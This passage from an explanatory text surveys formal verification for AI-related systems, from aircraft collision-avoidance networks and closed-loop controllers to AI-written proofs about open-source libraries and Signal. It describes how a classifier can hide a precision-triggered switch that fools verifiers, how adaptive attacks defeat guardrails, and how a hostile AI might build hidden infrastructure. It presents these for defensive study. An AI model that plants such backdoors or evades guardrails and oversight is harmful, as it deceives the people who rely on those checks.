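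Another way to repair the aircraft networks is to use the lookup table's advice wherever a network disagrees with it. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran networks on every point of a grid of situations and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In use, the system checks these exceptions first. With well-chosen networks, which were right at 97% or more of the points, the combined system needs almost a thousand times less storage than the full table for horizontal advice, and over ten times less for vertical advice.

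The resulting system agrees with the table at every grid point but may differ from it between those points. An earlier version of the method used verifiers to cover whole regions, with each aircraft's speed fixed at a single value. Full agreement makes the system only as safe as the table, so someone must still show that the table's advice prevents collisions.

### What tools can verify in a closed loop

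The yearly ARCH-COMP competition tests tools that verify a machine and its neural controller together. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the July 2026 edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The tools mostly work forwards. They enclose all possible starting states in a simple shape, calculate a shape that contains every state the machine could reach one step later, and repeat this until the time limit.

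Each shape is slightly too large, and the excess carries over to the next step. If every step made the shape 10% too wide and nothing shrank it again, after 50 steps it would be 117 times as wide as it should be. The verifier can therefore fail to prove a controller safe even when the controller behaves safely in every simulation.

| System and time covered | Result |
|---|---|
| Car behind another that brakes, 5 s | Verified by all four tools, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
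| Drone that must reach and hold a height, 5 s | Verified by CORA in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training, 6 s | Verified by CORA in 412 s and CROWN-Reach in 135 s |
| Same robot, trained to be robust | Verified by all four tools, in 2 to 33 s |
| Vertical aircraft advice, worst-case pilot response, 10 s | Verified for one starting rate of descent, violations for three |
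| Simple aeroplane, 2 s | Violation found |
| Cart balancing a pole, 10 s | Verified by CORA, but only for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | Unsolved |

The tools verified four of the other five benchmarks outright. In the fifth, a double pendulum, they verified one controller and found a violation by the other.

For the cart, CORA shrank the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original width, so the proof covers less than 3% of the original set of starting states. The docking problem has simple motion and a fairly small network, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft in a way that the tools can't easily enclose. For the robot, CORA needed 412 seconds with the ordinary controller and 2 seconds with the robust one, which suggests that training for verifiability also helps in closed loops.

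A safety proof for one update rate also can't be assumed to hold for another. The benchmarks assume that the controller updates its command at fixed intervals, but one tool, immrax, treated it as acting continuously. Under that assumption, the controller for a single pendulum failed a test that it passes with updates every 0.05 seconds.

None of the controllers has more than about a thousand neurons, whereas tools that check a network by itself can sometimes handle millions of parameters. The proofs also cover only seconds of operation. Teuber and colleagues object that a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is, which is a good reason to prefer barrier certificates and envelopes where engineers can find them. Progress has also been slow. The previous edition, described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), had five tools and the same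 12 benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues report that the four returning tools verified essentially the same problems as before. The main change was speed, and one proof for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Rules for language-model agents

Developers have begun to put similar guards around AI agents, which use a language model to run code, send messages or make payments. Nobody can verify the model, but a program can check each action against rules before it happens. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language for writing these rules and applies it to agents that run code, control robots or drive cars. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a payment (the trigger) and the amount is above a limit (the condition), the system asks the user to confirm (the response).

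Ordinary code can check the amount exactly, so this part of the rule works whatever the model has learned or an attacker has told it. But a rule about single actions can miss harm that builds up, much as the aircraft properties did. Under a limit of $500 per payment, an agent could still send ten payments of $500. A better rule keeps a running total *S* and allows a payment of *a* dollars only if *S* + *a* is at most 500. Then *B* = *S* − 500 is a barrier certificate, because the total starts at zero, overspending means a total above 500, and no permitted payment can take the total past 500. The proof holds only if every payment goes through the check, including payments by any program that the agent writes and runs.

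Payments are unusually easy to check because the effect of each action is a known number. The effect of a command that runs a script depends on the script, so a rule based only on the command's name may allow it to delete files. Developers can avoid this by putting the check where the effect happens, for example by having the operating system refuse all deletions outside one folder.

Many important rules have no such checkpoint. "Don't reveal confidential information", for example, depends on what a message means, and code can't calculate that. For these rules, *AgentSpec* can have the agent examine its own behaviour, which leaves the decision to a language model. The rule reliably triggers the examination, but nothing guarantees that the model's verdict is correct.

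Developers have to test a judge of this kind like any other model. If it catches all of 3,000 independent leaks in a test, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 for its miss rate on similar leaks. That limit does not apply when an attacker studies the judge, as the adaptive attacks on text detectors showed.

Asking the user instead avoids relying on the model, but it takes the user's time and attention. If a limit is so low that most ordinary payments need confirmation, users may start approving them without reading them. Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shields to interfere only when an action could lead to a violation. This is hard to do for agents because it requires a model of what each action can lead to, and nobody has one for everything an agent can do on the internet.

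## What can be guaranteed when AI writes software together with its proof?

A shield, a backup controller or a spending limit is an ordinary program, so it protects people only if its code is correct. Engineers have long been able to prove that a program meets its specification, but this took too much work for nearly all software. A famous exception is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). Its verification, finished in 2009, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In 2026, AI systems began to produce far longer proofs in weeks.

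### Why the author of a proof can be unreliable

In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, a small program called the *kernel* checks each proof and rejects it if any step is wrong. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the kernel will reject it and the model can try again.

Suppose 99% of an AI's proofs are wrong. It will need about 100 attempts on average to produce one that passes the proof checker, but that proof is as valid as one written by an expert. The AI's test scores therefore help predict how many attempts it will need, but the validity of the accepted proof doesn't depend on them.

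Retrying is much riskier with tests than with a sound proof checker, which rejects every wrong proof however many the AI submits. If a wrong program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a test suite, about five out of 5,000 wrong programs will pass. Choosing the best of many models by test score has the same problem.

### From a program to a theorem

Suppose a program reads a file whose first four bytes give a length n. It reserves n + 1 bytes of memory and writes a zero in the last one, at position n. The program stores n + 1 as a 32-bit number, which wraps round to 0 after 4,294,967,295. Producing a proof about this program takes five steps:

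1. Someone writes the specification. Here it says that for every input file, the program ends normally and never writes outside the memory it reserved.
2. Someone describes the machine mathematically, including what each instruction does and how the operating system may respond. For example, the system may refuse to provide memory, so the program has to cope with a refusal.
3. An AI agent searches for a proof. It has to show, among other things, that position n is inside the reserved block:

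$$n < (n+1) \bmod 2^{32}$$

4. This is false for n = 4,294,967,295, when the program reserves nothing and still writes the zero. The agent has found a bug. It changes the program to reject lengths above a million and searches again.
5. The kernel checks the finished proof against the original specification, which the agent isn't allowed to change.

A failed search doesn't always mean a bug. The specification may demand too much, or the agent may have missed a proof that exists.

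People usually keep control of the first two steps. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,595 sessions in which agents wrote proofs about part of a compression library. People approved every specification and model, and Rocq checked the proofs. The work also revealed that the code's behaviour was undefined in a case involving empty input.

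For the second step, engineers can describe either the programming language or the processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues for the processor. A proof about the compiled program also rules out errors that the compiler introduced, and it works for code in any language. The proof is longer, but this matters less when no person has to write or read it.

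### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

*Fuzzing* means running a program on many random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. For each library, developers write a *harness*, a small program that feeds in the inputs and defines what counts as a failure.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem that turned these tests into theorems. The project needed no separate specification because the harness already defines correct behaviour (*Pre-QED*, 2026). The theorem is that for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory errors or failed checks, whatever the modelled operating system does. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.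 Some harnesses also require, for example, that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original.

Claude, Anthropic's AI, proved such theorems for 239 harnesses across 123 libraries. This took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At the seL4 team's pace, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. That comparison overstates the AI's advantage, since machine-written proofs about machine code are probably much wordier, but the saving is still very large.

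Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of them for years. One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, made the library write past the end of a block of memory on certain inputs. A program with a bug like this can't be proved crash-free, so any such proof applies only to the repaired version and doesn't protect people who still run the old one.

The guarantee also depends on the modelled machine, which has a RISC-V processor and a fixed memory budget. Each program runs as a single thread, with all its library code built in. But Anthropic acknowledges that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different standard library that loads separately. The proof is good evidence that the source code lacks a given bug, but no proof covers the file on a typical laptop, which is a different program.

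Extending the proofs to x86 is hard. Leip compares two versions of a routine that checks whether two pieces of text match. The RISC-V version has 14 instructions and 4 jumps, while the optimised x86 version has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. By the end of October, Leip's team had published a proof covering full runs of an x86 program, but it assumes one specific processor and other conditions.

*Pre-QED* questions whether fuzzing harnesses are a good basis for verification. A harness calls a library in one particular way, so the theorem doesn't cover an application that calls the same functions in another order. The theorem is also fairly weak, since brake-control software can satisfy "never crashes" without ever applying the brakes. Stronger theorems are possible where a written standard exists. For example, Claude also proved that the compression code in the Linux kernel follows the published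 standard for its file format.

### Random testing and proof on the same programs

In the example with the length n, only one value in 4.3 billion triggers the bug. A tester trying 1,000 random files a second would take 50 days on average to find it. If the bug also required one particular value in a second four-byte field, the average would be 585 million years. Real fuzzers do better, because they favour extreme values and inputs that reach new parts of the code, and they would probably find the first bug quickly. But they still try one input at a time, while a proof covers every value of n.

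Several 2026 projects used both methods on the same software:

| Software | What testing found | What proof added |
|---|---|---|
| 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic) | Fuzzing missed some bugs for years | Hundreds more bugs, and no-crash theorems for 239 harnesses |
| Keel, a proved checker for Linux | No failure on 64 million inputs | Soundness for every input |
| A similar checker without a proof | Five numbered bugs on the same inputs, plus other failures | Nothing |
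| A new Python interpreter (OpenNET) | The same results as standard Python on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs | Agreement with a written definition of Python |

*Keel* (2026) gives the cleanest comparison because its two checkers received the same inputs and do the same job, which is to inspect certificates meant to show that a small program is safe to run inside the Linux kernel. If the 64 million inputs were independent, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about one in 21 million on Keel's failure rate. But an attacker needs only one bad certificate, and only the proof covers every certificate.

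The tests were still useful for Keel because its proof assumes that the compiled code behaves as the mathematical description predicts, and fuzzing can expose errors in that assumption. Similarly, the Python interpreter's proof is only as good as the definition of Python it uses. The random programs were used to compare the interpreter with real Python, and the remaining 0.05%, about 850 programs, involved known edge cases.

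In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents translated functions of standard Python into Lean and compared each translation with the original on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. By November they had finished 4,071 functions, and the project as a whole had covered about 16% of Python. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt memory.

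Attempting a proof can expose bugs even if nobody formalises it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using AI to find *logic bugs*, in which software breaks its own intended rules, usually without crashing. Fuzzers rarely notice these bugs. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two best methods were reading the code for flaws and trying to write an informal proof of correctness. The bug in the title lets a five-line program read memory that it has already given up, which the Rust language is supposed to prevent. Anyone can run those five lines and see the bug. But a successful informal proof guarantees nothing, because no kernel has checked it.

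Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a bug report is easier to trust than a proof because others can confirm a bug for themselves, while a mistake in the definitions can undermine an entire proof. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

### Proving that Signal keeps messages secret

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AI agents to verify security properties of libsignal, the library that implements the Signal messaging app's encryption. These properties guarantee much more than the absence of crashes. The proofs are about compiled code for ARM processors, the kind in most phones.

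The proofs cover how two phones agree on a first shared key and keep changing keys during a conversation. An eavesdropper can't learn the first key, and an attacker can't impersonate either person. If a thief steals the current keys, earlier messages stay secret, and later messages become secret again once the phones have exchanged new keys. Cryptographers had designed the protocol to have these properties, but code that implements it wrongly can lose them. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

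One agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs without supervision, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The work took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to read carefully and trust. This saves people a lot of reading, since there are 250 lines of proof for every trusted line, but the trusted part is still three times as long as seL4's code. Later projects can reuse the description of the processor.

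*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) also reports a test on two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed. The researchers put the bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases the agents produced a checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is more informative than a failed search for a proof of security, which could just mean that the agents weren't good enough. It also shows that the specification is strict enough to exclude the bug. But two known bugs are a very small sample, and they don't show how well the method would work on mistakes that nobody has found.

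The proofs cover only part of libsignal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that they concern a compiled harness for sessions and messages between two people, so they don't extend to group chats.

### Why this doesn't verify a neural network

A neural network also runs as a program, and an AI could prove that this program never crashes and that it multiplies and adds correctly for every possible image. The proof would still hold if someone replaced all the network's weights with random numbers, so it guarantees nothing about what the network has learned, which is stored in those weights.

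Pedestrians, like stop signs, have no definition in terms of pixels, so engineers can't state the theorem they want an AI to prove. The AI could propose a definition, but one accurate enough to be useful would itself be a pedestrian detector, and most likely another neural network. Engineers would have to test it on labelled photographs, which is the method they were trying to replace.

Keles compares this kind of software to a car seat. An engine has a precise job, but there is no formula for what makes a seat right.

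Some properties of networks, such as local robustness or the rules for aircraft advice, have exact definitions. Better proof search may help verify these properties, but checking a large network would still be difficult in the worst case.

### What could move into proved code

Engineers sometimes use a network for a task that has a formula. An emergency braking system has to decide whether a car can still stop in time. At speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, the car needs a distance of

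$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second, with half a second to react and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, needs about 43 metres to stop. A short program can compare this stopping distance with the measured distance to an obstacle, and an AI can write the program and prove that it always brakes when it should. Machine learning adds nothing to this decision, though it may still be necessary for detecting the obstacle.

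The same division works for other systems. The examples below apply it to cases where the inputs already have a clear meaning:

| System | Could be proved code | Probably stays learned or human |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Comparing distance with stopping distance | Recognising a person in a camera image |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Checking advice against the equations of motion | Predicting what the other pilot will do |
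| Drug pump | Enforcing a maximum dose per hour | Judging from symptoms how much a patient needs |
| AI agent with a bank account | Adding up payments and refusing any above the limit | Deciding whether an invoice is genuine |

Aircraft collision avoidance is an especially good candidate for proved software, because its early networks were used mainly to save storage and did not have to interpret camera images. A proved program could calculate safe advice directly, or at least reject unsafe advice from a network.

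The 2026 methods aren't ready for all of these jobs. The no-crash theorems establish that a program eventually finishes, but a brake controller has to finish within milliseconds. Many controllers also run several tasks at once, which the single-threaded model excludes. Enforcing a limit on payments or drug doses is a more realistic first use, because it needs little more than addition and comparison, and a one-second delay usually does no harm.

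## What can go wrong in a system that has been proved safe?

A program that limits the dose from a drug pump can have a flawless proof and still harm a patient. The limit may be right for adults when the patient is a child. The pump's motor may deliver more of the drug than it does in the proof's model. Or the hospital may run the program on a computer that rounds numbers differently from the model. Real systems have had all three kinds of problem.

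### A specification that misses what matters

Many Wi-Fi networks protect their traffic with the WPA2 protocol. When a phone joins one of these networks, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a key. Researchers had proved that an outsider can't learn this key and that the phone and router confirm each other's identity. But in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still read some of the traffic by resending the third message. This makes the phone install the same key again and reset a counter that keeps the encryption of each packet different. Two packets may then get the same encryption pattern, and comparing them can reveal their contents.

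The theorem was true, because the attacker never learns the key, but it didn't cover when a device may install the key. The proofs about the aircraft networks had a similar gap, because they covered single pieces of advice but not whether the aircraft stay apart.

A property missing from the specification is hard to notice, because a verifier can produce counterexamples only to properties that have been stated. Putting old bugs back into the code, as Google DeepMind's team did with Signal's library, can't reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of.

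Experts used to catch some of these omissions by reading each other's work. Keles points out that the compiler CompCert and the operating-system core seL4 went through extensive peer review, and that other researchers built verified systems on top of them. Bugs still turned up in both. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. The number of people able to review a specification has surely not grown nearly as fast.

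### A model that doesn't fit the world

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after its launch in 1996. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss at $370 million. The rocket's guidance software came from the older Ariane 4. One step converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had left this conversion unprotected because they had worked out that the number would stay small enough on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number overflowed and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed a moment earlier.

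The engineers reasoned informally, but a formal proof that used the same assumption would not have helped. Any proof assistant would accept the theorem "If the number stays below 32,768, the conversion never overflows." Unlike an informal judgement, though, the theorem states the limit, so the Ariane 5 team could have compared it with the planned flight path.

### A deployed network that differs from the verified one

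Computers store most numbers with limited precision. In 1991 a Patriot air-defence system in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The system counted time in tenths of a second, and its stored value for a tenth was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, its clock was slow by about a third of a second, during which the missile travelled more than 500 metres.

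Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) gives 2²⁴ again, because the format has no room for the extra digit. Therefore

$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}=0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad (2^{24}-2^{24})+1=1$$

In the more precise 64-bit format, both sums give 1.

Neural-network verifiers analyse an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how an attacker can exploit the difference. They hid the first sum inside a classifier of handwritten digits and used it as a switch. One result leaves the classifier working normally, and the other makes it give wrong labels. They built two versions:

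| Network | Accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic | Accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Switch set to fail in 32-bit | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Switch set to fail in 64-bit | 98.11% | 0.11% |

They then tried eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 digits. Every verifier missed the switch when the network was set to fail at a precision other than the verifier's own. Exact arithmetic would not have helped with the first network. The exact sum is 1, so a verifier would have correctly proved that the network behaves well in exact arithmetic, but nobody runs the network that way.

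Three more networks had switches that depended on the order of additions, which varies with the hardware, the software library and even the number of images processed together. On one graphics processor, a network scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time. That switch was the easiest to detect, and all the verifiers detected it. Half of them detected the second, and none detected the third. None of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried triggered the third switch, but some possible orders of addition would.

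Nobody would build such a switch by accident, so the attack matters most to people who use networks from a supplier they don't trust. Honest networks have a milder form of the problem. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

$$\mathrm{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{1+|x|}$$

In exact arithmetic, the softsign function, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding makes it fall from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. A single error of this size is harmless, but Manino and colleagues cite evidence that the combined rounding errors in a network can invalidate many robustness proofs.

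Szász and colleagues offer no fix, and they expect a practical one to need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network. One crude option is to make the proof allow for the worst possible rounding. When a computer adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, the error is at most about (n − 1)/2²⁴ times the sum of their sizes, by a standard result in numerical analysis. For 1,000 numbers with an average size of 0.1, this is about 0.006. For the three numbers in the hidden switch, it is about 4. A verifier that replaced the exact answer of 1 with "between −3 and 5" could not exclude 0, so it would not produce the false proof. But these allowances build up from layer to layer, and proofs with thin margins would fail. In fixed-point arithmetic, which in effect works with whole numbers, the order of addition does not affect the result as long as nothing overflows.

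### Mistakes in the verifiers

Engineers could also verify the network's actual code, since tools for checking ordinary software do model rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known correct verdicts. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11%, an incorrect one for 3%, and none for the rest, so roughly a fifth of the verdicts they gave were wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer of a network at a time.

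It is harder to catch a specialised network verifier in an error, because usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. If no tool in the yearly competition finds a counterexample, the organisers treat the property as true unless they have hidden one themselves. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, did the reverse and built networks that are robust by design. One of their building blocks subtracts two ReLUs with the same input s:

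$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s+1)$$

The result is never negative, because s + 2 is always larger than s + 1. But suppose a verifier considers the two ReLUs separately for s between −2 and 2. The first is at least 0 and the second is at most 3, so it gets a lower bound of −3. Of the 46 problems that used this idea, no tool proved more than 36. These are the results for all 225 problems, every one of which has the answer "robust":

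| Tool | Proved | Wrongly reported a counterexample | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 35 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 65 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 98 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 122 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to rounding. Some problems set ε at 99.9% of the distance to the nearest real counterexample, which leaves almost no room for error. Some of their labels are also less certain than others. For 22 of the problems, the evidence that no counterexample exists is an attack that searches numerically from 50 random starting points, which doesn't prove that there is none.

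Troxell and colleagues also found a more serious bug, which produced false proofs, when they tested networks that were deliberately not robust. To prove that a sign always gets the label "stop", a verifier has to show that no other label can win. One popular tool checked the other labels in turn but, with a certain option switched on, reported only the last result. If "priority road" could win but the last label checked, "no entry", could not, the tool declared the network robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

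### What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

Some researchers argue that certain guarantees for AI are impossible in principle. How much this matters to an engineer depends on which systems their theorems cover.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who reads each one and decides whether it may run. Programs must never perform some forbidden action, such as opening a safe. The theorem is that no set of rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one, if each approval needs evidence that a computer can check in a finite time. It applies to the set of all programs in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.

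A short program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which Pérez-Acle lists as an open problem, is true. A gatekeeper that could approve every safe program of this kind could also recognise every computation that never ends, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no general method can do that.

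The theorem still allows proofs about many particular programs. A program that loads a number and returns it is safe, and a gatekeeper can check this by reading two instructions. The gatekeeper can also reject every program it can't prove safe, including some harmless ones, as the Linux kernel's checker for add-on programs does. Its users lose very little when it refuses to run the Goldbach program.

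Pérez-Acle also measured how often the difficulty arises. Among all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, cautious methods reached a verdict on safety for 98.2% and were never wrong. In a sample of 2.2 million longer random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all of these. An adversary can create the difficulty deliberately by writing a program that gets the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then does the opposite. A time limit makes safety decidable, but a gatekeeper that is always right will then need about as long to judge such a program as it would take to run it. A cautious gatekeeper can avoid this work by rejecting the program.

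Some rules are harder to enforce than a ban on one action. For example, a rule might require a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. If one run has published more of its report than the other, the program may be leaking information about the secret, or the other run may just be slower. Without a deadline, we can't always tell which by watching the runs. Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by requiring a visible event, such as a call to an audit system before the program changes any file, because a finite record can then prove that the program complied.

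The safety part of the theorem builds on *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects to popular summaries that treat the paper as proof that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. The objection seems right, since designers don't have to verify every possible program and can choose one they know how to verify.

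A second theorem concerns *guardrails*, the filters that block forbidden requests to chatbots. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to prove that for every checker there is a true statement it can't verify, and concludes that any policy will miss some harmful prompts.

The theorem covers all checkers, but the unprovable statement is about program length, not harm. It has the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Suppose a checker could prove a statement of this form for a large enough n. A program shorter than n bits could then search for such a proof and print the x it mentions. This is a contradiction, because the proof shows that no program that short can print x.

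A guardrail can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a user asks for bomb-making instructions and adds a million random characters, a filter can block the request after reading the first line. The conclusion about evasion therefore doesn't follow from the theorem. A bank's chatbot that accepts only 100 approved questions is also a simple counterexample to that conclusion. It rejects many harmless prompts, but a harmful prompt gets through only if it is on the list.

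NIST (2026) presented the result as a reason to continuously monitor and update the security of AI systems. That is good advice, but the adaptive attacks that defeated twelve published defences are much better evidence for it.

### Can advanced AI come with a guarantee?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out an ambitious plan for proofs about AI. In this plan, a *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation instead of a certainty. The UK research agency ARIA has funded related work through its Safeguarded AI programme.

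The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where feasible, it should err on the side of caution. A model for a delivery drone might allow for gusts twice as strong as any on record but leave out the contents of the parcels. Engineers who are unsure which model is right can use several, each with its own probability.

Even a perfect verifier can't make up for errors in the other two components:

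$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{violation, if the model is right}) + P(\text{model wrong}) + P(\text{harm outside the specification})$$

Suppose the verifier proves that the first term is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. Then the limit on the total is at least 1.0001%. Proving a limit a thousand times smaller for the first term would lower the total limit only to about 1.0000001%.

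Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* focuses on the model. Dickson argues that the plan is far more ambitious than structural engineers' simulations of the forces on a bridge. Bridge designers calculate tolerances for a few well-understood forces, but Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a verifier could derive safety.

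Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has proposed a similar programme with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied in the online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers already have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits. Another participant objected that these models depend on measurements and are simplified differently for each use. The participant wrote that even a highly educated person given only the fundamental equations could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Engineers allow for such gaps with large safety margins.

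Another objection in the same discussion seems stronger to me because it applies even where the physics is irrelevant. Suppose a program sends a series of normal requests to a database on the internet, and these happen to trigger an unknown bug that destroys the data. This could happen even if the program provably does exactly what its owner wants. To prove that the program never damages anyone else's system, the verifier would need a model of every system it might contact, including that system's bugs.

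Proving that a biological design is harmless is harder still. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

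Omohundro responds to the general difficulty by arguing that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because "we are designing our systems so that they can be verified". When others pressed him, he said he wants to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, for example by proving that a certain class of adversary can't extract a cryptographic key. This is a narrower aim than proving that an advanced AI always acts safely. An untrusted AI could also design software or hardware and supply a proof that the design meets its specification, and a trusted checker would then verify the proof. Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and the machine-written proofs about Signal and the open-source libraries support this prediction.

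The narrower aim looks achievable for software, because engineers can describe a processor or a key exchange almost completely. But it would leave some dangers in place, and one participant pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and said that his long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, which is as much a political condition as a technical one. Better theorem provers don't help much with the broader aim, because they don't supply the missing model of the world.

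### Keeping track of the assumptions

Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power often organise their evidence in a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure. The main claim is split into smaller claims, each with its own evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. The evidence can include proofs, tests, expert judgement and records from operation.

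DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the airborne software standard DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with proofs. They must justify that their method never reports a false property as proved, and must state and justify the assumptions behind each analysis. Some tests must still run on the type of computer used in the aircraft, because a proof about the code can't show that the hardware matches the model used in the proof.

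A small safety case for the simulated car in a crosswind might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Check during use |
|---|---|---|
| The network obeys its steering rule for every permitted reading | Proof by a network verifier | Ordinary code tests the rule at each step |
| Any controller that obeys the rule keeps the car on the road, if the next two claims hold | Proof in a proof assistant | None needed |
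| The position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 | Tests against a more accurate instrument | Comparison with a second sensor |
| The wind never shifts by more than 1 per time step | Weather records for the route | Wind gauge |
| The car's computer reproduces the verified network closely enough | Limits on rounding errors, and tests on that computer | Confirmation that the installed software is the approved version |

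Proofs support the first two claims completely, but the car's safety also depends on the other three. If the wind gauge records a shift of 1.3, the second theorem no longer applies, even if the car is still in its lane. The operator can use the table to see which claim has failed and which proof depended on it. An alarm set at 0.8 would be more useful than one set at 1, because it would go off while the guarantee still holds.

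Safety cases are harder to maintain for AI systems than for aircraft. Lee and colleagues note that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and that a supplier may update a model without telling the companies that use it. If the model behind the AI agent with a $500 spending limit is updated, the proof of the limit still holds, but any test of how well the agent spots fake invoices applies only to the version tested. The company therefore has to record which version each piece of evidence covers and repeat the tests when the model changes.
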